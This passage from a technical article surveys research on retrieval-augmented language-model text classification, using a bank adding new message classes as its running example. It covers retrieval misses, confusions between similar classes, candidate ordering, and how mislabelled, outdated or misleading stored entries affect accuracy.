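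Gupta and colleagues gained more by adding the classes that their reader often confuses with the retrieved ones than by raising k. Finding these confusions requires labelled messages.

Average recall over all classes is a poor guide to recall on a new one, so the bank has to measure the new class separately. Staff collect messages that belong in the class and count how often its entry appears in the top k, which takes little effort because it doesn't involve the reader. Thirty messages are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to choose a precise k. If the entry appears for 27 of them, the true recall could be from about 73% to 98%.

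### Patents: when retrieval made results worse

Emer and colleagues used language models, with and without retrieval, to sort 10,000 American patents from 2019 into subclasses of the Cooperative Patent Classification, an international scheme with codes such as G06F for digital data processing. A patent has 2.3 subclasses on average. With retrieval, the prompt listed the 20 subclasses whose definitions best matched the patent's title and abstract, and the system discarded any answer outside that list. Without retrieval, the model had to produce codes from memory.

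They had fine-tuned BERT-for-Patents, a BERT model pretrained on patents, on 50,250 older patents. They restricted it to the same 20 subclasses by setting its output to zero for all others.

| Model | Micro F1, any subclass | Micro F1, 20 retrieved | Macro F1, any subclass | Macro F1, 20 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no examples | 0.455 | 0.358 | 0.164 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with examples | 0.525 | 0.387 | 0.320 | 0.246 |
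| Gemma4-12B, no examples | 0.389 | 0.356 | 0.049 | 0.228 |
| Gemma4-12B, with examples | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| BERT-for-Patents | 0.592 | 0.449 | 0.208 | 0.095 |

Retrieval lowered micro F1 in every row. When the prompt had no examples, it raised macro F1, as it did for the three weaker language models in the study. A model working from memory probably relies on the codes it knows best, and a list of definitions helps it use the others. Labelled examples helped Qwen more than definitions did, and adding definitions to the examples lowered both scores.

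The most likely cause is that the retriever left out correct subclasses. The best evidence comes from the trained encoder, which uses neither the prompt nor the definitions, so only the restriction can have lowered its score. F1 is twice the number of correct labels divided by the sum of the labels assigned and the true labels. The encoder always assigns at least one label per patent, so with the same cut-off the restriction cannot increase the total number of labels it assigns. Its micro F1 fell from 0.592 to 0.449, which is 76% of the earlier value, so its number of correct labels must have fallen to 76% or less. The retriever therefore left out at least 24% of the labels that the encoder had been getting right.

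Qwen's micro F1 fell by similar proportions, to 79% of its earlier value without examples and 74% with them. Omitted subclasses could explain the entire drop, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

The retrieval prompt told the model to "Prefer OVER-INCLUSION to under-inclusion" and allowed up to seven labels. If a patent has two correct labels and the model gives seven, the model's score on that patent cannot exceed 2 × 2 / (7 + 2) = 0.44. The prompt without retrieval also asked for high recall, in milder terms, but it did not list 20 plausible codes.

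Emer and colleagues also cut each definition in the prompt to 220 characters. The retriever used longer versions, so the cut could mislead only the reader. In the bank's most detailed virtual card entry, the same cut would remove most of the second exclusion, which covers using a new plastic card on a phone.

Another possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens on each prompt. Twenty definitions of 220 characters take up about 1,100 tokens. The prompts with examples also contained four example patents, the patent to be classified and the instructions, so some probably exceeded the limit. Software normally cuts an overlong prompt at the end, where Emer and colleagues put the list of permitted subclasses. Cutting that list would help explain why retrieval hurt Qwen more when the prompt had examples.

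Emer and colleagues do not report recall at 20, which would show how much each cause contributed. They chose 20 candidates because ten often omitted relevant subclasses and 50 made the prompts too long. A direct test would be to add the missing correct subclasses to each list and run the reader again. Any remaining loss would come from the prompt or the definitions.

The study gives reason to be cautious about retrieval, but it is weak evidence about new classes, because even the rarest subclass had four training patents. The scheme is also public, so its codes were probably in the language models' pretraining data and the models could do without the list. A model could not do without it for a class that the bank created last week.

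Rare classes may not need a language model. Emer and colleagues retrained the encoder with a loss that gives less weight to easy "no" answers, and showed it patents from rare subclasses more often. Its macro F1 rose from 0.208 to 0.410, higher than that of any language model they tested, and its micro F1 rose to 0.616. On 10,000 European patents, its F1 for the rarest fifth of subclasses rose from zero to 0.180, compared with 0.045 for Qwen with examples. These methods need at least one example to repeat or reweight, so they cannot help a class that has none.

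Candidates can also come from a trained classifier. Emer and colleagues took the 5% of patents about which the retrained encoder was least certain and gave a fine-tuned Qwen the encoder's 25 most probable subclasses as candidates. Micro F1 on those patents rose from 0.298 to 0.378. A bank could combine the two sources, taking old classes from its existing classifier and new ones from the class store. Finding the old classes would then not depend on how well their descriptions match, and the new classes could still be candidates.

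### Listing every class instead

If the prompt contains every class, retrieval misses cannot happen. The bank's 78 descriptions fit easily in a current model's prompt, and even the patent scheme, with more than 600 subclasses, would take only about 33,000 tokens at 220 characters per definition. Emer and colleagues did not try this. Their prompts without retrieval listed no classes.

Gupta and colleagues made the comparison with Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

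| Texts | Classes | All classes in the prompt | 20 retrieved classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 100 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Scientific abstracts | 134 | 56.6 | 52.4 |
| Shop products | 351 | 65.5 | 72.3 |

Retrieval did worse on the two shorter lists and better on the longest. The three sets differ in many ways besides length, so these results don't establish that retrieval becomes the better approach somewhere between 134 and 351 classes. The reader's ability also matters. In Wu and colleagues' test on bank messages, readers with three and four billion parameters did better with 15 retrieved classes than with all 77. Neither study compared the two approaches using one of the strongest current models, which should handle a long list best.

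When the prompt lists every class, the answer can depend on their order. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) attributes this to how language models encode word position. Kumar found an extreme case in a diffusion language model, a type that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The prompt listed all the labels and ended with a row of blanks, one for the yes or no on each label in order. On news articles the model answered "yes" to the first label every time, and when Kumar reordered the labels, the error moved to the new first label. Asking about one label at a time raised macro F1 from 10.9 to 38.2 out of 100, but it takes one run of the model per label. Ordinary language models may not fail so badly. An operator can check by shuffling the list and counting how many answers change.

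Retrieval saves less money than its shorter prompts suggest. A full list of classes is the same for every message, and many providers charge much less for repeated parts of a prompt. Retrieved candidates change with each message, so providers charge full price for them.

A bank with 78 classes and a capable reader can therefore start with the full list and add retrieval only if tests show that it helps. Retrieval is more likely to help with a small reader or several hundred classes. If the bank uses retrieval, it can include a new class's description in every prompt for the first few weeks, whatever the class's rank. This adds about 60 words to each prompt and prevents retrieval from missing that class. The reader will also see the new class when it classifies unrelated messages, so the bank should count how many of those it wrongly assigns to the class.

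## Choosing between similar candidates

In Emer and colleagues' patent test, most of the drop in performance probably came from the retriever omitting the right class. On BANKING77 messages, the retriever rarely omits the right class, and most errors are choice errors, in which the reader picks another candidate. *DeepTaxon* describes a similar gap for species images, where the right species is often among the closest matches but much less often the closest one.

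Choice errors are hard to remove partly because a good retriever keeps only classes that resemble the message, and classes that resemble the same message tend to resemble each other. If a message has a cosine of at least c with each of two class entries, the two entries have a cosine of at least 2c² − 1 with each other, which is 0.62 for c = 0.9. For a message about virtual cards, the retriever has already removed classes that any reader could rule out, such as "exchange rate". The reader still has to choose between "virtual card request" and "order a card", which depends on the bank's conventions.

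Using retrieval to cut 78 classes to 15 removes mostly easy wrong answers and leaves the similar classes that are hard to tell apart. Retrieval does not create this difficulty, because the full list contains the same similar classes.

In question answering, the retrieval systems that found the most relevant passages also returned the most distracting ones, according to *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model a question with an irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. With embedding retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one passage in the top ten with an effect above 0.8. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that reranking the results increases the effect, probably because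 passages that mislead the retriever tend to mislead the language model too.

Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, nearly isolated the choice between similar classes. Their task is to label sentences from election manifestos with one of 56 codes, grouped into seven policy domains such as the economy. In one test, they told four inexpensive models the correct domain and listed only its codes, about eight on average, so the right code was always a candidate. The models chose it for 50% to 55% of sentences, compared with 23% for always choosing the domain's most common code.

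### Often-confused classes and boundary rules

Gupta and colleagues use labelled texts to find out which classes the reader mixes up, and then help it with those. Their largest test has 351 product categories from the online shop Flipkart, with Qwen3-32B as the reader. The preparation has four steps:

1. Run the system with ten candidates on the labelled training texts, and count how often the reader mistakes each class for each other class.
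2. Give each class a partner, which is the class it is most often confused with in either direction.
3. Take the most frequent confusions, enough to cover 75% of the errors. Show a language model each misclassified text and ask what in it points to the correct class.
4. Have the model condense its answers into one boundary rule for each pair of classes.

For a new product, the system retrieves ten classes and adds the partner of each, which gives 18 candidates on average. The prompt also includes the rule for every pair whose classes are both candidates. One rule separates bar glasses from ordinary glasses, since sellers call both "tumblers". It assigns a product to bar glasses if the text stresses cocktails or double-walled steel, and to ordinary glasses if it mentions juice, water or everyday use at the table.

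The table gives the errors as percentages of the 3,880 test products.

| Candidates and rules | Correct class missing | Wrong choice | All errors | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 retrieved | 14.0 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 66.7 |
| 10 retrieved, with rules | 14.0 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 68.8 |
| 10 retrieved and their partners | 1.9 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 74.2 |
| 10 retrieved and their partners, with rules | 1.9 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 76.7 |

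The simplest system's accuracy is 70.5%, calculated by subtracting the rates of retrieval misses and wrong choices from 100%. This calculation works only if both rates are shares of all products. A caption in the study instead describes wrong choices as a share of the products whose correct class was among the candidates, which would put the accuracy at about 73%. The full system's error counts contradict the caption. Of its 737 errors, 73 were retrieval misses. The other 664 are 17.1% of all products, which matches the reported figure, and 17.4% of those with the correct class among the candidates.

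Adding partners to the candidates recovered the correct class for 12.1% of products, but choice errors rose by 6.4 points, so accuracy rose by only about half as much as recall. When the correct class was among the candidates, the reader chose it 82% of the time without partners and 78% with them. The rules raised the rate with partners to 83%. They reduced error more with partners (4.8 points) than without (2.4 points), probably because a rule applies only when both of its classes are candidates.

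Plain retrieval needed 50 candidates to match the 98.1% recall of ten classes and their partners.

Gupta and colleagues also rewrote the pairwise rules as notes on single classes, which helped less. Each note lists the features that distinguish one class, without naming another. Choice errors fell from 21.9% to 18.5% with the notes and to 17.1% with the rules. Macro F1 rose from 74.2 to 74.8 with the notes and to 76.7 with the rules. A rule can name the one feature that separates two particular classes, while a note has to distinguish its class from every class it might be confused with.

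Some of the remaining 737 errors come from overlapping categories, and better rules would not fix them. In 114 errors, the reader chose "Car Interior" instead of "Car Interior & Exterior", a near-duplicate elsewhere in the catalogue. Another large group involves "Fusion Wear", which by definition mixes Western and ethnic clothing. The owner of the class store could merge duplicates like these, which would help more than a stronger reader.

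The rules lengthen each prompt from 1,344 to 7,139 tokens and raise the median time per product from 0.43 to 0.88 seconds. Gupta and colleagues checked 50 of the rules and accepted 87% on average, rejecting the rest as wrong, incomplete or unhelpful.

### Comparisons with full lists and fine-tuned encoders

The next table compares the method with plain retrieval, two fine-tuned encoders and listing every class on all three of Gupta and colleagues' datasets. The figures are macro F1 out of 100.

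| Method | Contract clauses (100 classes) | Scientific abstracts (134) | Shop products (351) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes in the prompt | 57.1 | 56.6 | 65.5 |
| 10 retrieved | 54.3 | 53.4 | 66.7 |
| 20 retrieved | 56.3 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| 10 retrieved and their partners, with rules | 58.9 | 57.7 | 76.7 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 75.4 | 72.9 | 80.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 78.1 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

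Plain retrieval beat the complete list only on the shop products, but the full method beat it on all three datasets. The full method's lead on the abstracts could be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues resampled data from a separate run and estimated that lead at 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 1.2. MIPROv2 and GEPA, two programs that automatically search for a better prompt, scored below the complete list on every dataset.

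With the full, clean training data, the encoders scored highest on every dataset, leading by about 20 points on clauses and abstracts. Gupta and colleagues also tried smaller shares of the product data.

| Share of training data | Examples per class | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Partners and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |
| 25% | about 9 | 44.0 | 47.7 | 69.9 |
| 50% | about 18 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
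| 100% | about 35 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

With a tenth of the data, the method beat the encoders by a wide margin, but the rules contributed little to this lead. The method scored about 70 with 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, which is below the 72.3 that plain retrieval of 20 classes reached with no labelled data. Its advantage came mainly from a reader that already understood the product names. The pattern was similar when half of the training labels were replaced at random, with the method scoring 70.1 and the encoders about 41.

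The encoders' scores also fell more than the method's when the test texts changed. Across nine kinds of distortion, such as misspellings and missing words, ModernBERT lost 17 points on average, RoBERTa 9 and the method 5. When each text was cut to its first few words, the losses were 57, 43 and 18 points respectively.

### A new class has no errors to learn from

Every class in these tests had labelled examples. A class that the bank has just added has none, so it has no confusion counts, partner or rules. It can become a candidate only through its own ranking, while an old class can also be added as another class's partner. For example, a message about a new virtual card class might bring in "order a card", its partner "card delivery" and a rule for telling those two apart, but no rule about virtual cards. The extra old candidates could make choice errors on the new class more likely. Gupta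 and colleagues did not test this.

The bank can write rules from its knowledge of the classes instead. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write rules from class names alone, and these helped the weaker of their two small readers much more than the other. Li and Fang put hints for some easily confused codes in their prompt, including one for separating general statements about equality from promises to expand welfare. Models still labelled many statements about equality as welfare expansion, which was one of the most frequent confusions. Li and Fang did not run the prompt without the hint, so it may have reduced the confusion, but a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the reader applies it correctly.

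Half of the missing confusion counts may be available on the first day, because the bank can rerun the system on its labelled messages from the old classes with the new class in the store. Each old message that the reader now labels "virtual card request" is evidence of a confusion, and a language model can use it to write a rule. Some of these messages may be real requests for virtual cards that staff filed elsewhere before the class existed, and those can serve as the new class's first examples. The bank would still need labelled messages from the new class to measure how often requests for virtual cards end up in old classes.

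Rules written by a strong model can help weaker readers. With rules written by Qwen3-235B, the average macro F1 of three readers with two to four billion parameters rose from 59.9 to 71.4 on the shop products, partners included, compared with 66.7 for Qwen3-32B with retrieval alone. Rules based on Qwen3-235B's errors also raised the scores of four other readers by 7 to 10 points, so a bank's rules can stay the same when the reader changes.

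### Stronger readers

Replacing the reader with a stronger model is the most dependable way to reduce choice errors. Li and Fang ran an inexpensive model and a more capable one from each of four companies on the same 30,000 sentences, with all 56 codes in the prompt. The more capable model scored 10 to 16 points higher in every pair, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol also outperformed a small reader on the bank messages.

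Stronger models still confuse some classes. The manifesto scheme has a code for statements in favour of limiting economic growth, but models often label these statements as environmental protection. In three of the four model families, the stronger models made this error on 60% to 64% of such sentences, and the weaker ones on 38% to 51%. The stronger models may follow the everyday meaning of the sentences more consistently, which leads to more errors when the scheme departs from that meaning. A boundary rule is the natural remedy for such cases, because a model cannot work out the scheme's convention.

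Human coders also disagree about similar classes, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns occupational codes to short job descriptions from a health study, using only the official definitions and example job titles. The right code was among the 30 retrieved for 87.8% of 36,062 jobs. It ranked first for 34.5% of jobs before a language model reordered the candidates and for 41.4% afterwards, and the final accuracy was 42.6%. Coders at different centres had agreed with each other on 51% to 56% of the jobs, so part of the remaining error comes from the labels.

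Many of the system's errors were between neighbouring codes. It labelled 47% of "market gardeners and crop growers" as "field crop and vegetable growers" and got only 4% of them right. In the health study, the codes were for estimating exposure to hazards such as dust and pesticides, and 90% to 99% of those estimates were correct, depending on the hazard, because similar jobs carry similar risks. For workers who were actually exposed, the range was 73% to 98%. A bank can likewise tolerate confusion between two classes that go to the same team.

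### Reasoning before answering

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven ways of prompting ten models on five classification tasks with few classes, such as news topics and sarcasm. Simple step-by-step reasoning before answering typically added one to three points on large models. More elaborate methods, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens for little or no further gain, and some lowered the scores of small models.

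Reasoning may help more when the classes are numerous and similar. Li and Fang raised the reasoning setting of their four inexpensive models. The three that had already reasoned briefly in the standard test gained 0.8 to 2.6 points. Mistral Small, which had not reasoned in that test, gained 13.6 points and overtook Mistral's larger model, which ran without reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning.

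The size of the gain also depends on how researchers obtain the direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out that many models reason in writing even when told to give only the answer, and that 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined did nothing to prevent this. For the most accurate of their 36 models, step-by-step reasoning added 2.7 points over simply asking for a direct answer. It added 16.0 points when the researchers prevented written reasoning by beginning the answer themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. Small reported gains such as Guo and colleagues' could therefore understate how much reasoning contributes. Users cannot switch reasoning off in current flagship models, so operators who use them can only choose how much of it to pay for.

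### The number and order of candidates

Lin, Seth and colleagues (*Overwhelmed by Choice*, 2026) gave models between 5 and 640 options with exactly one correct answer. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Smaller models declined much faster. Adding up to 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text changed accuracy by less than seven points on average, so prompt length was not the main cause of the decline. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of the small models tested with it but did not stop the decline.

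Li and Fang found that shortening the list helped even when it had only 56 codes. When the prompt named the correct domain, showing only that domain's codes raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points. This supports using retrieval with a weak reader, provided the shorter list contains the right class. The partner classes that Gupta and colleagues added made the list longer but still helped, because recall rose by more than choice errors did.

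The models in Lin and colleagues' tests also favoured options near the start of a long list. With 160 options in the diagnosis task, three models took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. A retrieval system can take advantage of this by putting the best match first, though the gain may be small with few candidates. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several orders for five retrieved passages, including some that put the best matches in the positions the model favours, and none was significantly better than a random order. Misleading passages also rank high, and the favoured positions help them as much as they help relevant ones.

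One remedy for long lists is to shuffle the options several times, collect the model's answers and have it choose among them. Another is to split the list into small groups, have the model pick a winner from each, and repeat with the winners until one remains. With 160 options, Lin and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was 57.5% accurate in a single pass, 76.5% with shuffling (an average of 6 calls to the model per question) and 71.0% with groups (42 calls). The gain from shuffling is uncertain, because a repeat with five random seeds for the same model, task and number of options averaged 54.4%.

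The order of the candidates can change individual answers even when it has little effect on overall accuracy. When Li and Fang reversed the order of the codes within each domain for GPT-5.4-nano, accuracy moved by 0.3 points but 24% of the labels changed. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A bank can run the reader on the same candidates in two orders and have staff first check the messages that get different labels, since at least one of the two labels must be wrong.

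## When the retrieved material is wrong or misleading

A reader can pick the wrong candidate even when every entry in its prompt is correct. When an entry is wrong, a capable reader may do worse than a poor one, because it will apply a mistaken rule as readily as a correct one. The bank depends on the reader's ability to apply entries for virtual cards and every other new class.

| Problem | Example at the bank | What the reader should do |
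|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A stored message asking for a virtual card has the label "order a card" | Disregard the label |
| Outdated entry | "Lost card" still covers stolen virtual card numbers | Disregard the old rule |
| Similar but irrelevant entry | The retriever returns a message about buying a gift card online | Disregard the message |
| Correct entry that contradicts what the model learned | "Urgent request" covers only business customers | Follow the entry |

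A wrong label and a correct label based on an unusual rule look the same to the language model. Suppose a stored message reads "My card is blocked and I'm stranded abroad" and has the label "general enquiry". An employee may have misfiled it, or may have applied a rule that only business customers count as urgent. The model should ignore the label in the first case and follow it in the second, but the prompt does not show which applies.

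### Adding examples and reversing their labels

The clearest experiment on this is in *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system built at Meta to screen requests to AI image generators. The system stores 7,050 requests, each with the label "safe" or "unsafe" and a short explanation by a language model. For each new request, it retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones. The reader, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, then gives the probability that the request is unsafe. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the reader on one dataset, with retrieved examples in the prompts, and did not change its weights after that.

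Chen and colleagues scored the system by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off for "unsafe" moves from strict to lenient. The area is 1 if the system ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. On a second dataset, the system scored 0.229 with its original store. Without retraining it, they added 1,691 labelled examples, and the score rose to 0.791.

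The added examples came from the same datasets as the test, so the result applies to an operator who already has labelled texts of the kind the system will receive, which the bank does not have on launch day. The dataset may also make the task easier than it looks, because all its unsafe texts come from a collection of harmful requests and all its safe ones are image captions. A few examples of each could teach the reader to tell captions from requests. On another dataset, which resembled the training data, the score was already 0.917 and rose to 0.985 with the added examples.

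Chen and colleagues then reversed every label in the original store, removed the explanations and ran the system on the test requests from its own training dataset. It labelled 8,142 of the 8,184 safe requests (99.49%) unsafe, but only 1,115 of the 9,076 unsafe requests (12.29%) safe. It labelled 93% of all requests unsafe.

Chen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to recognise harmful content. On harmful requests, this training usually outweighed the reversed labels. Harmless requests are harder to recognise because they are defined only by the absence of harmful content. When the prompt contained two very similar requests labelled "unsafe", the reader therefore had little basis for choosing a different label. The missing explanations may also have contributed, since they did not test the store with correct labels and no explanations.

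The asymmetry also affects everyday use. A moderator can block a new kind of harmful request within hours by adding an unsafe example, but adding a safe example may not stop a false alarm. Chen and colleagues list this as a weakness to fix. A bank's reader has no safety training about the difference between "order a card" and "virtual card request", so its behaviour with wrong labels is probably closer to the 99% than to the 12%.

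### A store with some wrong labels

In real stores, some labels are wrong, but not all are reversed. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels, mainly with the commercial model Jev as the reader. The texts were requests to a digital assistant, legal clauses and requests that needed a particular software tool. Correct examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points compared with a prompt without examples.

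Bodner then changed 30% of the labels in the store. Jev's accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels came from all classes at random, and by 7.0 points when they came from the three classes most similar to the right one, which people are also likely to choose by mistake. After the 7.0-point drop, Jev was only 0.7 points more accurate than with no examples, a difference that could be due to chance. With 10% of the labels changed to similar classes, the loss was 1.8 points. Jev lost less accuracy than most models. With 30% wrong labels, six others lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them were clearly less accurate than with no examples.

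Scattered errors do limited damage because correct examples outnumber them. In a separate test, Bodner showed Jev three correct examples with each text, on texts it nearly always got right. Relabelling one of the three cost 2.9 points, relabelling two cost 11.4 and relabelling all three cost 38.2. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the chances of one, two or three wrong labels among three examples are 44.1%, 18.9% and 2.7%. The expected loss is then

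0.441 × 2.9 + 0.189 × 11.4 + 0.027 × 38.2 ≈ 4.5 points,

which is close to the 3.9 points that Bodner measured on other texts.

Mislabeled examples do more harm when they share the same wrong label. Changing several examples to one wrong class lowered Jev's score by 13.2 points more than spreading them over different wrong classes. New classes are especially vulnerable to this. Before virtual cards launched, for example, staff had no better label than "order a card" for a customer who asked for an online-only number. Any such messages still in the store share that wrong label, and the retriever will find them closest to a new virtual card request.

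When staff are unsure about a label, they should remove the example, because deleting examples lowered Jev's score by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them did. However, deleting the last correct example lowered the score by 10.1 points more than deleting the second, so a class should keep at least one correct example.

Wrong labels matter this much partly because a reader gets most of its benefit from examples by copying their labels. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B retrieved examples for two tasks on political texts, then compared the result with taking the most common label among the same examples. Taking the most common label, which requires no language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral 7B gained from the examples.

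### Entries that used to be correct

An outdated entry is hard to detect because it was once right, and the retriever does little to filter it out. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a time limit from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions. In *HoH* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, retrievers that were good at finding relevant documents also returned outdated ones more than half the time.

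Most evidence on how models treat outdated material also comes from question answering. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They took the questions a model answered correctly with no document and gave it a document stating the old answer. A Llama model then got 30% of these questions wrong, and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

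The higher figures are the better guide to classification, because a classifier's prompt normally instructs the reader to apply the descriptions provided. The reader cannot follow new descriptions and reject old ones unless it can distinguish between them.

Dates alone do not make it clear enough that a rule has lapsed. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document and told them the current date was either before or after the rule lapsed, and the answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the rule stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. So if the bank wants to keep a record of the old rule in its "lost card" entry, it should write "Stolen virtual card numbers belonged here until 1 March" instead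 of just adding a date.

The bank can replace the old description more easily than the stored examples. It owns the store and needs only one description per class, but each old message has its own label. Mishra and colleagues tested what happens when an operator updates the definitions but not the examples. They swapped the definitions of two common categories, such as assassination and terrorism in reports of political violence, and kept the category names. The table gives F1 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over categories in proportion to their size. In the last two columns, an answer counts as correct if it follows the new definitions.

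| Texts | Old definitions, old examples | New definitions, old examples | New definitions, relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences on party policy | 0.570 | 0.433 | 0.563 |
| Reports of protests | 0.639 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| Reports of political violence | 0.806 | 0.392 | 0.793 |

Relabelling the examples recovered most of the loss. In a harsher version of the test, Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different name. Mistral 7B's F1 was about 0.02 with the old examples and between 0.49 and 0.70 with relabelled ones. When the bank moves stolen virtual card numbers out of "lost card", it should therefore find the stored messages about them and relabel those messages the same day.

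### Similar entries that do not apply

A correctly labeled example can still be useless for classifying a particular message. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons. Weak matches also lower accuracy. A prompt with the two closest examples from each of 49 policy categories covers every category, but most of the 98 examples have little to do with the sentence being classified. Mistral 7B scored 0.513 with that prompt and 0.551 with only the eight closest examples overall.

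Bodner's results help explain the harm. When he replaced the retrieved texts with random texts that had the same labels, Jev lost only 1.8 points. The examples had worked partly as a shortlist of likely labels, and that shortlist was still correct. Examples chosen entirely at random also have the wrong labels, which probably does more harm than the irrelevant texts.

Retrieval can mislead the model about a new class even if no entry is wrong. If the store has 500 messages for "order a card" and five for virtual cards, nearly all the messages closest to a virtual card request may be about plastic cards, and the prompt will keep repeating the same label. Bodner included at most three examples per class in most tests, which keeps one old class from dominating the prompt.

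### Correct entries that the reader resists

A reader model can also fail by ignoring a correct entry. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse whenever they had to contradict what they had learned, except on tasks that needed no knowledge. In classification, the class name often causes this conflict.

Azizi and colleagues swapped the class names in their test of invented routing rules and did the same on three standard tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews. One small decision model's accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.136. It scored 0.569 with neither names nor definitions, so it was following the wrong names rather than guessing. Three general language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters lost 30 to 55 points.

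Examples may not override the usual meaning of a familiar class name either. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave small language models eight randomly chosen examples with the labels swapped, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative". A Llama model with eight billion parameters labelled 92.5% of reviews correctly when given correct examples and 47.4% when given swapped ones. It gave the swapped label to the other 52.6% of reviews, so the swapped examples disrupted its usual labelling without teaching it the new one. The study also reports that models overrode the usual meaning in exactly 0% of cases, but this measure is always 0% because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

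Chen and colleagues' reader followed reversed labels far more consistently, at least for safe requests. They had fine-tuned it to use retrieved examples, and those examples were the closest matches in the store. Either difference could explain the gap.

Fine-tuning on a task can have the opposite effect. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the original labels and tested them with reassigned definitions. Agreement with the old meanings rose by 5 to 29 points, while agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one of six cases, by 2 points.

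The same problem affects rules that an operator removes. *LPG* (2026) tested models that check texts against a written safety policy. For each unsafe text, the researchers deleted only the rule it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for such checks, changed its verdict in 36%. Deleting an entry from the store may therefore not stop a specialised reader from applying it.

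How closely a model follows a definition also depends on the subject. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, swapped the definitions of labels and measured agreement with the original labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.35 to 0.17 at sorting posts about mental health. It had probably learned the meanings of the logical labels more firmly. When definitions on the logical task were plainly false, GPT-4 declined to answer, which none of the three smaller models did. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an operator cannot count on a newer model refusing in the same way.

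Most language models stay confident when the class description they are given is wrong. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to find toxic comments in five datasets, sometimes using a definition from a different dataset. Definitions narrower than the dataset's own made the models flag too few comments, and broader ones made them flag too many. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had. A bank that watches for low confidence would therefore miss a faulty description.

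Even correct guidance, in the form of definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts, fixed only 34.8% of the errors that the models made without it, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. The model that was easiest to correct, Mistral Small, was also the easiest to mislead. It started out 78% accurate, then fixed up to 73.7% of its errors with a borrowed definition and spoiled up to 21.0% of its correct answers, which is about 16 comments in 100 in each case.

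### What reduces the damage

Checking labels by hand helps only in proportion to the number checked. In Bodner's store with 30% wrong labels, staff who checked a random tenth of the entries would have recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost. Checking the tenth that the retriever returned most often recovered 1.0 point, but the difference could be due to chance. A new class may have only a few dozen examples, so the bank can check all of them.

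Automatic filtering has worked less well for labels. Bodner removed stored examples whose labels Jev disputed, and accuracy was 80.0% with the filter and 80.2% without it. This type of filter deletes mistakes, but also correct examples of unusual rules, which the reader needs most. For a class the model doesn't know, the filter could remove nearly everything useful.

Using document dates has worked better in question answering. Ahmed and colleagues reordered retrieved documents to favour recent ones. Outdated documents then overturned a smaller share of correct answers, with a drop of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour outdated documents. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also cites VersionRAG, which tracks successive versions of documents and answered 90% of questions about them correctly,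 compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

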